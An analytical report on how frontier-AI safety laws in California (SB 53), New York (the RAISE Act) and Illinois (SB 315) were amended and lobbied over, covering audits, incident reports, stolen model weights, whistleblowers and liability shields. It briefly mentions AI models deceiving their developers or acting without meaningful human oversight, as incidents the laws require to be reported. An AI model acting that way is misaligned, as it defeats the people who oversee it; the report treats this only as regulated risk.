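The coalition's letter of 12 July cannot show who had the audits removed, because the committee added them after that date. Respondents to a draft of the expert report had complained that there were too few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards. That was a reason to delay the audits, but the bill already gave the industry more than four years.

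Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million went against the coalition's public argument that the bill should regulate risky models whatever the size of their developer. The coalition had quoted the expert group's warning about size thresholds. The higher threshold made it harder to argue that the bill would hurt start-ups, an argument that had badly damaged SB 1047. But it meant that a company with $400 million in revenue could train a frontier model without publishing a safety framework.

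The July text of SB 53 required companies to report any theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them has a working copy of the model. SB 1047 had also treated theft itself as an incident. Under this clause of the signed law, a company must report a theft only if someone is hurt as a result, and by then the thief may have had months to remove the model's safeguards. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, described this danger in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

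**Whistleblowers.** The new definition covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which leaves out contractors, including the outside testers who try to make models misbehave. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press for *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm from insiders revealing proprietary information. He did not name the companies, and he thought some of their concerns were legitimate.

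The same article is wrong that employees are protected mostly after harm has occurred. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, protects a safety employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt yet. It also protects reports that the company has broken the law, and other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower statute. But SB 53 doesn't protect an engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger that breaks no rule, which is a narrower gap than the article claims but still a serious one.

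The legislature could have settled who asked for these changes by releasing its records. Wiener's spokesperson, Erik Mebust, said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Wiener told the committee that he had worked on the amendments with stakeholders "including the administration", according to a transcript published by CalMatters. But when San Francisco Public Press requested the records, the Senate Rules Committee released only letters sent to other committees. It withheld communications with Wiener and his staff under an optional exemption. Wiener said he could not recall the details.

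### Where the companies stood

By 11 September, nine organisations had registered opposition to SB 53, compared with the 165 opponents of SB 1047 counted by the San Francisco Public Press. Four of the nine would have dropped their opposition if the bill changed. Companies also lobbied more quietly in 2025, according to Transformer, making their case more in Wiener's office than in opinion articles. They complained about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and inconsistent state laws.

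Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In its letter of support, which committee staff reproduced, it said it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It acknowledged that SB 53 would formalise what Anthropic and many of its rivals already did, but argued that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. This is a good argument for regulation, though it also suited Anthropic's commercial interest.

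Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence the bill, according to state records cited by the San Francisco Public Press. Like all such totals, the figure may include work on other bills. Mebust said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance", but did not say what this involved.

SB 53 resembles the changes Anthropic had requested to SB 1047 in July 2024. Under SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks, there is no new regulator, incident reports are normally due in 15 days instead of 72 hours, and contractors have no whistleblower protection. But SB 53 leaves out the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had also proposed, so it is weaker than Anthropic's proposal in that respect.

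On 11 August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to federal testing of its models. The letter from its head of global affairs, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not mention SB 53, and OpenAI was not among the bill's registered opponents.

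Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies can run tests a state cannot, including those that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned against creating an AI version of the 1970 California Environmental Quality Act. In a public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) blamed that law for making housing much harder to build. Lehane added that Chinese developers were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain if those laws slowed their American rivals.

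The proposal was seriously flawed because a company would have counted as compliant once it signed the EU code, whether or not it kept its commitments. The code also does not require developers to publish their safety frameworks in full. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted that OpenAI wanted harmonised rules, because the company had never set out principles for federal regulation. The signed law includes only a small part of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter.

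Google took no public position. Meta expressed mild approval after the bill passed, though it had started a super PAC that August to resist AI regulation in California. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill throughout. It argued that the bill would make companies plan for speculative harms, but it also objected to a $100 million computing-cost test that was not in the July text.

The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 57 votes to 7, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) gives 45 to 7 without a roll call, probably an earlier count. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, after passing the first version unanimously.

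### What the law requires

A large developer's framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, reduces risks, secures unreleased models, uses outside evaluators and manages models it runs internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company could set a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous and comply with the law by following it. It could also weaken the framework later, as long as it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

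Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases a new model, on matters such as its intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outsiders were involved. Developers can include this information in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model, instead of writing a separate report.

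Under SB 53, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 gives the attorney general no special right to see the full version.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. The fine is for a missing report, a false statement or a broken commitment, and victims can still sue for the harm itself under existing law. It is therefore misleading to divide the fine by the number of deaths, as the San Francisco Public Press did when it calculated $20,000 a life if 50 people die.

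### How it has worked so far

SB 53 may cover relatively few companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and counts only OpenAI as large. The San Francisco Public Press had named five companies as covered, those two plus Anthropic, Google and Meta. Few training figures are public, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the law applies to a company.

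The public can read developers' frameworks and model reports, but incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state must publish anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports every year, starting in January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot know how many incidents, if any, developers have reported. A fine would be easier to notice because the attorney general has to go to court to seek it.

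### A sound compromise, or existing practice made law?

Newsom presented the law as a way to "boost innovation and protect public safety" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). He also called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*), and New York later copied much of its text. Its defenders argue that only a modest law could pass. CSIS likewise found that, across the states, bills that mirrored industry practice became law and stricter ones failed.

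Woodside called the disclosure rules "evidence-generating policy", because legislators who do not yet know which harms will occur can use the information to write better laws. Transformer pointed out that published frameworks may also help people who sue after an accident, by showing a court what precautions were normal in the industry. Even Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, thought SB 53 might be worth passing, although he doubted it would ease most people's worries about AI.

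Critics saw SB 53 as written to suit the companies it regulates. KQED headlined its story *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said the law was "nowhere near good enough" if it was the only AI safety law California ever signed.

As critics say, most of the required documents already existed. Legislators acknowledged this in the law, but found that some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough. The law's main achievement is that a company can no longer quietly ignore a commitment it has published, or stop publishing commitments when a competitor stops.

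SB 53's main weakness is that the state has few ways to find out whether a company has violated it. The expert group's principle was "trust but verify", and most of the late changes weakened the verification. With no auditor and no ready access to blacked-out passages, the attorney general depends largely on the companies' own reports and on the few employees the law protects. The bill could have required audits from 2030 and prompt reports of stolen model weights and still been based on disclosure, since neither requirement would have told companies how to build their models. Whether Newsom would have signed that version is unknown, because the legislature withheld records that might show what his office asked for.

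## How was New York's RAISE Act rewritten after it had passed?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, agreed to replace nearly all of it with text based on California's SB 53. The rewritten act kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added a new state office, but it dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and most of the early warnings, and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

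### How chapter amendments work

After a bill passes both houses in New York, the legislature can hold it for months before delivering it to the governor, whose time to decide starts only on delivery. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that Hochul had until the end of the year to act. She called for the bill on 8 December, which gave her until 19 December, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

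The governor privately negotiates changes to a bill, called chapter amendments, with the sponsors and legislative leaders, then signs the bill as it passed, and the legislature enacts the changes in its next session. The name comes from New York's practice of numbering signed bills as chapters of the year's laws. Drafts of the amendments are not public, and journalists learned what Hochul wanted from people who had seen hers.

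The sponsors negotiate knowing that a veto could leave them with no law. Once the governor has signed, the legislature could in theory refuse to pass the agreed changes and keep the original law. Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, told the San Francisco Public Press that if this happened, legislators would be "not doing our jobs correctly". A legislature that broke such a deal would also struggle to negotiate future ones.

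Hochul made her signature conditional on the amendments, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts, and the legislature passed them. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so the stricter version was apparently in force for eight days.

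### What legislators removed before the vote

The bill had already lost its third-party audits and whistleblower protections by the time it reached Hochul, though accounts differ on the timing. CSIS says the audits were removed in the signed text, while MultiState lists both provisions as missing from the final law without saying when they were removed.

The printed versions of the bill show that legislators removed two provisions before it passed. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's text required a yearly audit. It also protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported a substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Both provisions were still in the Senate's amended version of 3 June, but neither is in the version that passed, the Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Legislators introduced that version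 on 9 June, three days before the vote, according to the history in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*.

Legislators made other concessions that day. Under the earlier text, a developer shared responsibility for a harm that someone else inflicted if its work made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the new text, the developer shared responsibility only if its work was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable. Legislators also deleted a clause that would have stopped developers from using contracts to shift their liability to customers.

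The fines had changed on 3 June. The original bill capped them at 5% of a developer's training costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, while the amended version capped them at $10 million and $30 million. This lowered the maximum for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on training.

No public record shows who asked for these changes. Eight organisations, including NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, had already opposed the bill in a joint letter, published in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The sponsors may have been responding to such critics or trying to secure votes.

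### What Hochul's rewrite changed

Hochul's draft replaced the whole bill with SB 53, almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislative leaders rejected a straight copy, and for several days a veto looked likely. The leaders then won back some provisions, described in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, by the journalist Issie Lapowsky, gives further details of the draft. The table compares the draft with the bill that passed and with the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

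| Issue | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban | No ban |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | As in Hochul's draft |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
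| Incidents to report | Those showing an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly those that have caused harm | As in Hochul's draft |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Knowledge or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Knowledge only | Knowledge or reasonable belief |

The June bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban. The final law leaves the decision to the developer. A developer breaks the law if it releases such a model when its own safety framework rules that out, but the act provides only for a fine, because the rewrite also removed the attorney general's power under the act to seek court orders.

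The June bill required developers to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, as it normally would if the model could help design a pathogen. Under the final law, developers need not report such a theft until it results in death or injury.

The June clause on theft was already in the New York bill in March 2025, about six months before California's legislators narrowed theirs. It therefore cannot have begun as a deliberate improvement on California's weaker clause, which is how the San Francisco Public Press describes it.

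As in California, a developer must still report a model's deception, even if no harm has occurred, when it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lapowsky was also not quite right, then, that the new wording requires reports only after harm. The Public Press objected that a company would have to predict the scale of a disaster accurately before this duty applied. The law requires less than that, but it leaves the developer to judge its own model's risk. The 72-hour deadline that the sponsors saved therefore applies to a much shorter list of incidents.

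A revenue test exempts companies that spend heavily on training before they sell much. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by Ilya Sutskever, which has no revenue but may be training very large models. If it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, it will still have some duties, such as reporting incidents. But the attorney general can fine only large developers, so a company like this faces no penalty for breaching them.

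One of Lapowsky's sources complained that the rewrite "let China off the hook", which is probably an overstatement. The June bill covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), a method DeepSeek had reportedly used. But the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company that distilled one model for $6 million would have been exempt anyway.

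The final law is stricter than the June bill in a few respects. It lowers the number of deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe from 100 to more than 50, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Large developers must register with this office, name their main owners and pay its costs.

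The office can write rules, including new reporting requirements if it finds that they would promote safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad. The office might use it to require early reports of stolen weights, though companies could argue in court that the legislature had already decided against requiring them. Industry therefore has a reason to keep lobbying in New York after the law takes effect.

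### How much of the law is California's?

The San Francisco Public Press estimated that the provisions New York took from California are about 95% identical to California's text, but it did not explain how it measured this. The figure is plausible, since the two laws define catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in nearly the same way.

But the estimate covers only the "industry-friendly provisions" that New York borrowed, and borrowed text will resemble its source. The sections on registration and the office's general rule-making power, which have no counterpart in California, take up 59 of the amendment's 455 lines, or about 13%.

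Counting matching words is also a poor way to compare what laws do. Replacing "15 days" with "72 hours" barely changes the percentage of matching words but cuts the deadline by four-fifths. The Public Press went too far in calling the two laws almost indistinguishable in effect. The match shows that New York's text came from California's statute, but not who persuaded Hochul to use it, because anyone could copy a published law.

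### The campaign against the bill

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, began campaigning in June 2025. It argued in a memo to legislators that the RAISE Act and other AI bills went "far beyond targeted oversight", according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025).

Transformer found in state records that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year. One, with the firm J Strategies, was for "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising online petitions. The network had also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising by early October. Google showed the network's advertisements against the RAISE Act more than six million times for almost $60,000. Some of the network's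 Facebook advertisements offered viewers a form letter to send to the governor's office.

These sums are modest for a technology lobby, and they also paid for work on other New York bills. The campaign continued into December, when The American Prospect reported that the network was texting New Yorkers to urge them to oppose the act. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists while negotiating the amendment.

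The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers and researchers, wrote to the leaders of both houses on 10 June to oppose the bill. On 23 November it began running advertisements warning that the act would "stifle job growth", according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Its members include New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. The bill exempted universities' academic research, so it would have had little direct effect on them, although their researchers may depend on models that companies release openly. Membership alone does not show that a university approved the advertisements or knew about them.

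NetChoice asked Hochul to veto the bill, arguing in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* that it would punish developers for other people's crimes and violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak. The First Amendment argument would apply equally to SB 53, which also makes companies publish documents about risk.

Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, asked Hochul and the sponsors to match California's law. Its president, Julie Samuels, argued in December that this would create "a national standard". The request was easier to grant because Hochul could do so and still sign a safety bill. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

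However, Hochul does not seem to have simply followed the group's wishes. Lapowsky's anonymous sources, who disliked the governor's draft, told her that it went further than Tech:NYC had asked and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's during earlier talks. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

### Fundraising and public support

Both sides raised money for Hochul's 2026 re-election campaign while the bill awaited her decision, according to two New York Times reports cited by the San Francisco Public Press. On 3 October, Bores co-hosted a Manhattan fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000, with AI experts and software engineers among the guests. Hochul later travelled to San Francisco to raise money with the help of Samuels and the investor Ron Conway, whom the Public Press describes as a principal backer of Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to the bill.

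Sources suggested to The American Prospect that Hochul had let the bill linger to get as much as she could from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that donations "have no impact on government decisions". The timing looks bad, but it cannot show which donors, if any, changed her mind. Supporters had also given generously, yet she proposed to delete the bill.

The Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in favour of the bill. Supporters included safety groups and AI researchers, but also some start-ups and venture capital firms, so the network did not represent all of "little tech". The count understates the opposition, though, because one letter can represent many companies. The trade groups' joint letter came from eight organisations.

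Transformer and the Public Press both cite a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, but neither names who commissioned it or gives the wording of the question. The wording matters a great deal because most people had probably never heard of the bill before a pollster described it. The poll suggests that Hochul risked little by signing a strong bill, but it is weak evidence that voters would have noticed the difference between that bill and California's.

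In December more than 150 parents also asked Hochul to sign the bill as it had passed. Some of them had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media, according to their letter (The Tech Oversight Project, *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul*, 2025). Their grief made the appeal powerful, but the bill dealt with mass casualties and would have done little about those harms.

### The sponsors' account and the governor's

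Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading AI companies a draft in 2024 and another that December, before introducing the bill. He said some companies offered "very substantive engagement", but Californian venture capital groups did not and later became some of the loudest opponents. Senator Wiener made a similar complaint about Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator in 2024.

The sponsors nevertheless presented the final law as a victory. Gounardes told City & State that it was "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes's claim was defensible in December 2025, when the only comparable state law was California's. In January he was more candid about the talks, telling the Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach, that "we could not get them to see our point of view", and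 that he might try to restore what he had lost.

Hochul wrote in her signing memo that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That criticism is fair for the release ban, because the bill did not define an "unreasonable risk" or "appropriate safeguards". Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". But vagueness does not explain the other changes. The original threshold of $100 million in training costs was as specific as the later one of $500 million in revenue, and cutting the fine did not clarify any of the bill's duties.

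Her other reason was the lack of federal rules. Devoe said that New York's approach "should be a model for the nation", and Hochul wrote on the day she signed that the state was "setting the national standard". Two large states with the same rules come closer to a national standard than two with different ones. President Trump had also signed an order on 11 December directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). California's already enacted text may have looked like the safer choice, though Hochul did not give this reason in her memo.

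Lapowsky pointed out that copying California would add little, because the largest developers would have to obey SB 53 anyway. The main gain would be a second attorney general able to punish violations. The case for a common standard is strongest for definitions and published documents, since companies could prepare one safety framework for both states. It is much weaker for fines, because a company can follow the same rules in two states even if one state's fines are ten times as large.

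## Why did mandatory audits survive in Illinois?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Legislators in California and New York had removed similar requirements from their bills in 2025, and technology trade associations fought them again in Illinois. This time OpenAI and Anthropic, both likely to be audited, supported the bill. A month earlier they were backing rival bills, one of which would have shielded developers from lawsuits over catastrophes.

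### The liability shield

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026 and described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* The bill would have protected developers from liability when a frontier model caused or materially enabled "critical harms", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

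The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* set three conditions for the shield. The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety framework and followed it until the model's release. At release, it must have published a report summarising its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks. The bill waived both publishing conditions if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

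A developer with a similar framework could instead qualify by committing to the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency test its models. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to accept much the same two substitutes for California's rules.

The shield would have covered negligence, and it would have protected developers more in larger disasters. Suppose a developer ran every test in its framework but carelessly overlooked a result showing that its model could guide someone through making a pathogen. If 200 people then died, their families would have had to prove that the developer was reckless to win damages. If 60 people died and nobody else was hurt, the shield would not have applied unless property damage reached $1 billion.

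Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that a company's state of mind typically does not affect its liability for a highly dangerous activity (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Courts might not put AI development in that category, but the liability shield would have blocked ordinary negligence claims too. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little.

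### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic came out against SB 3444 in April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, called the bill's liability shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since the shield did not cover smaller harms, but Anthropic's position was consistent with the shared liability it had proposed in California in 2024.

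Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill required large developers to write and follow a plan that, if it worked, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. It also banned them from using or releasing a model that posed such a risk, and required a yearly audit. Companies with popular chatbots also had to plan for risks to children.

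The text of SB 3261 let the attorney general fine a chatbot company for breaking the bill's rules, for example by ignoring its own plan. Munis reported that developers would be liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, but the text did not make such harm a violation in itself.

### OpenAI's change of position

In April an OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported SB 3444's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that Transformer obtained. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help create common national standards, and had been "silent" on the safe harbor. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's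 head of global affairs, later called the blanket support an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

This explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's main legal effect. SB 3444 described what a safety framework had to contain for a developer to qualify for the shield, but it did not require anyone to publish one. Without the shield, companies would have had almost no reason to comply.

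OpenAI now endorsed SB 315, a bill with mandatory audits. It may have been responding to criticism. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Transformer also suggested that Lehane might be "reading the room", as politicians were growing more worried about advanced AI.

SB 3444 never came to a vote. The Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May and, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments Committee the next day. Cunningham himself became a co-sponsor of SB 315.

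### What SB 315 kept

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced SB 315 on 13 May. The bill had been a placeholder in the Senate since January 2025, so she could replace its text and skip several early steps.

Transformer describes SB 315 as a new version of SB 3261, but it also drew on a third bill, SB 3312. Edly-Allen had filed that bill in February, with the same title and lead state agency as SB 315. The summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) does not mention an audit. SB 315 appears to combine the lighter structure of SB 3312 with the audit from SB 3261. The table compares the two rival bills with the law.

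| Issue | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Optional; helps earn the shield | Required; must be able to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk | Required; no minimum standard |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk | No ban | Forbidden | No ban |
| Third-party audit | None | Yearly, from 2027 | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Theft of model weights | No duty to report | Always reportable | Reportable only if death or injury follows |
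| Deadline for incident reports | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Child safety duties | None | Yes | None |
| Maximum fine for large developers | None | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Lawsuits after a catastrophe | Barred if the developer meets the conditions | Existing law applies | Existing law applies |

Most of SB 3261's stricter provisions were replaced with wording largely from California's law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement provisions of the three state laws nearly identical; the audit is the main exception.

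### How the audit works

The yearly audit covers the law's whole section on safety frameworks, including its rules on model reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. The auditor must describe any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

The auditor does not judge the quality of the framework, so a company that promises to run one weak test for biological risks, and runs it, passes that part of the audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) therefore calls the requirement "relatively modest" and notes that experts still disagree about what a good safety benchmark would be.

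Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy, with redactions on the same grounds as in California. SB 3261 would have let the attorney general read the full report. SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency ask for the report, but they will get it with redactions. The state may therefore have to sue to learn everything the auditor found.

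### The May amendments

On 13 May the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. Six days later, Edly-Allen filed a full rewrite of the bill. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the May amendments followed requests and recommendations from the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. Schweikert does not say who asked for which change, though some of the changes offer clues.

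The rewrite, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. These requirements addressed Curran's complaint, and he later became a co-sponsor.

The amendments protect trade secrets by letting a developer make auditors work on site, restrict their note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality rules on them. Anthropic was the only developer among the four sources of amendments, so it may well have asked for this. Another change requires large developers to file disclosure statements naming their main owners and to pay the emergency management agency's costs of administering the law. The agency had an obvious reason to want those payments. The amendments also added requirements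 for frameworks and delayed the framework and audit duties from 2027 to 2028.

One change to SB 315 specifies that the bill creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue a developer simply for violating it. Schweikert describes this change as clarifying that the bill creates no civil liability, which is too broad because the attorney general can still seek fines. Another section preserves every remedy under existing law, so a victim's family could still sue for negligence and might use a damaging audit report as evidence. SB 3444 could have blocked their lawsuit.

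On 21 May, the day of the Senate vote, Edly-Allen used a second amendment (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026) to delete a clause from the rewritten bill. The clause had said that a company was not responsible, as the developer, for versions of its model that an unrelated company had modified. The final law does not specify who is responsible for those versions, and the deletion came with no public explanation.

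The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 that day, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

### Were the opponents right about the audits?

NetChoice opposed the audits in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), which it sent to a House committee on 26 May. It argued that nobody had written auditing standards for frontier model safety or certified anyone to apply them, so companies would risk fines of up to $3 million for failing to meet a requirement that was impossible to meet. The Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association also called the requirement premature, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

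SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not say which ones, and no official has to approve an auditor. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, warned after the rewrite that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, they could look for a lenient one that barely meets the experience requirement.

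But the audits are feasible. If a framework promises that two outside teams will test each model for biological risks before release, an auditor can check the contracts, dates and results without judging how dangerous the model is. Accounting firms already do similar work when they check whether a company follows its own data security rules. NetChoice also claimed that the bill did not define what the audits should assess, although the Senate's text lists what each report must contain. The maximum fine for a first missed audit is $1 million, and the $3 million limit applies only to later violations.

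Vague frameworks are a more serious obstacle. The NYU Stern Center quotes one company's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could find that the company had violated it. SB 3261 would have required auditors to flag passages too unclear to check, but SB 315 does not, so a developer can make its audit easier by promising less.

In part of its testimony, NetChoice criticized provisions that were no longer in the bill. These were a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of harm to children based on "severe emotional distress". Both are in SB 3261, but neither is in the version of SB 315 that the Senate had passed five days earlier. NetChoice also objected to the phrase "no meaningful human oversight". That phrase is in SB 315, but California's law already uses similar language.

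NetChoice suggested that Illinois first study whether qualified auditors could exist and start the audits only once standards were ready. This would have left the start date open, perhaps indefinitely, because firms have little reason to train frontier auditors before anyone has to hire them. The NYU Stern Center expected the law itself to create demand for auditors and standards.

Illinois's audits apply only to large developers with revenue above $500 million, the same threshold as in California and New York. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the coalition of start-ups and investors that had campaigned against New York's RAISE Act, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. He argued that $500 million was "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. More companies will probably cross the fixed threshold over time, but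 they should be able to afford an audit.

He had a better point about start-ups that adapt other companies' open models, because the deleted clause had left their position unclear. They might count as frontier developers and have to publish basic information about their models and report incidents, but they would not need an audit unless they also passed the revenue threshold.

Kudon also complained that the audits broke with the idea of "three states all following the same framework". His coalition had fought one of the two laws he now wanted Illinois to copy. The audits depart from the text the states share but do not conflict with it. A company can publish one framework for all three states and hire one auditor to check it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises companies to build a single programme for all three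 laws.

NetChoice predicted that frontier development would move to friendlier states. But according to Crowell & Moring, the law applies to any frontier developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the developer is based. To avoid the audits, a company would have to stop serving Illinois, not just move out of the state.

### Why the audits survived

The later start date probably helped, since it gave auditors time to prepare, but it cannot be the main explanation. The audits in California's SB 53 would not have begun until 2030, and legislators removed them anyway.

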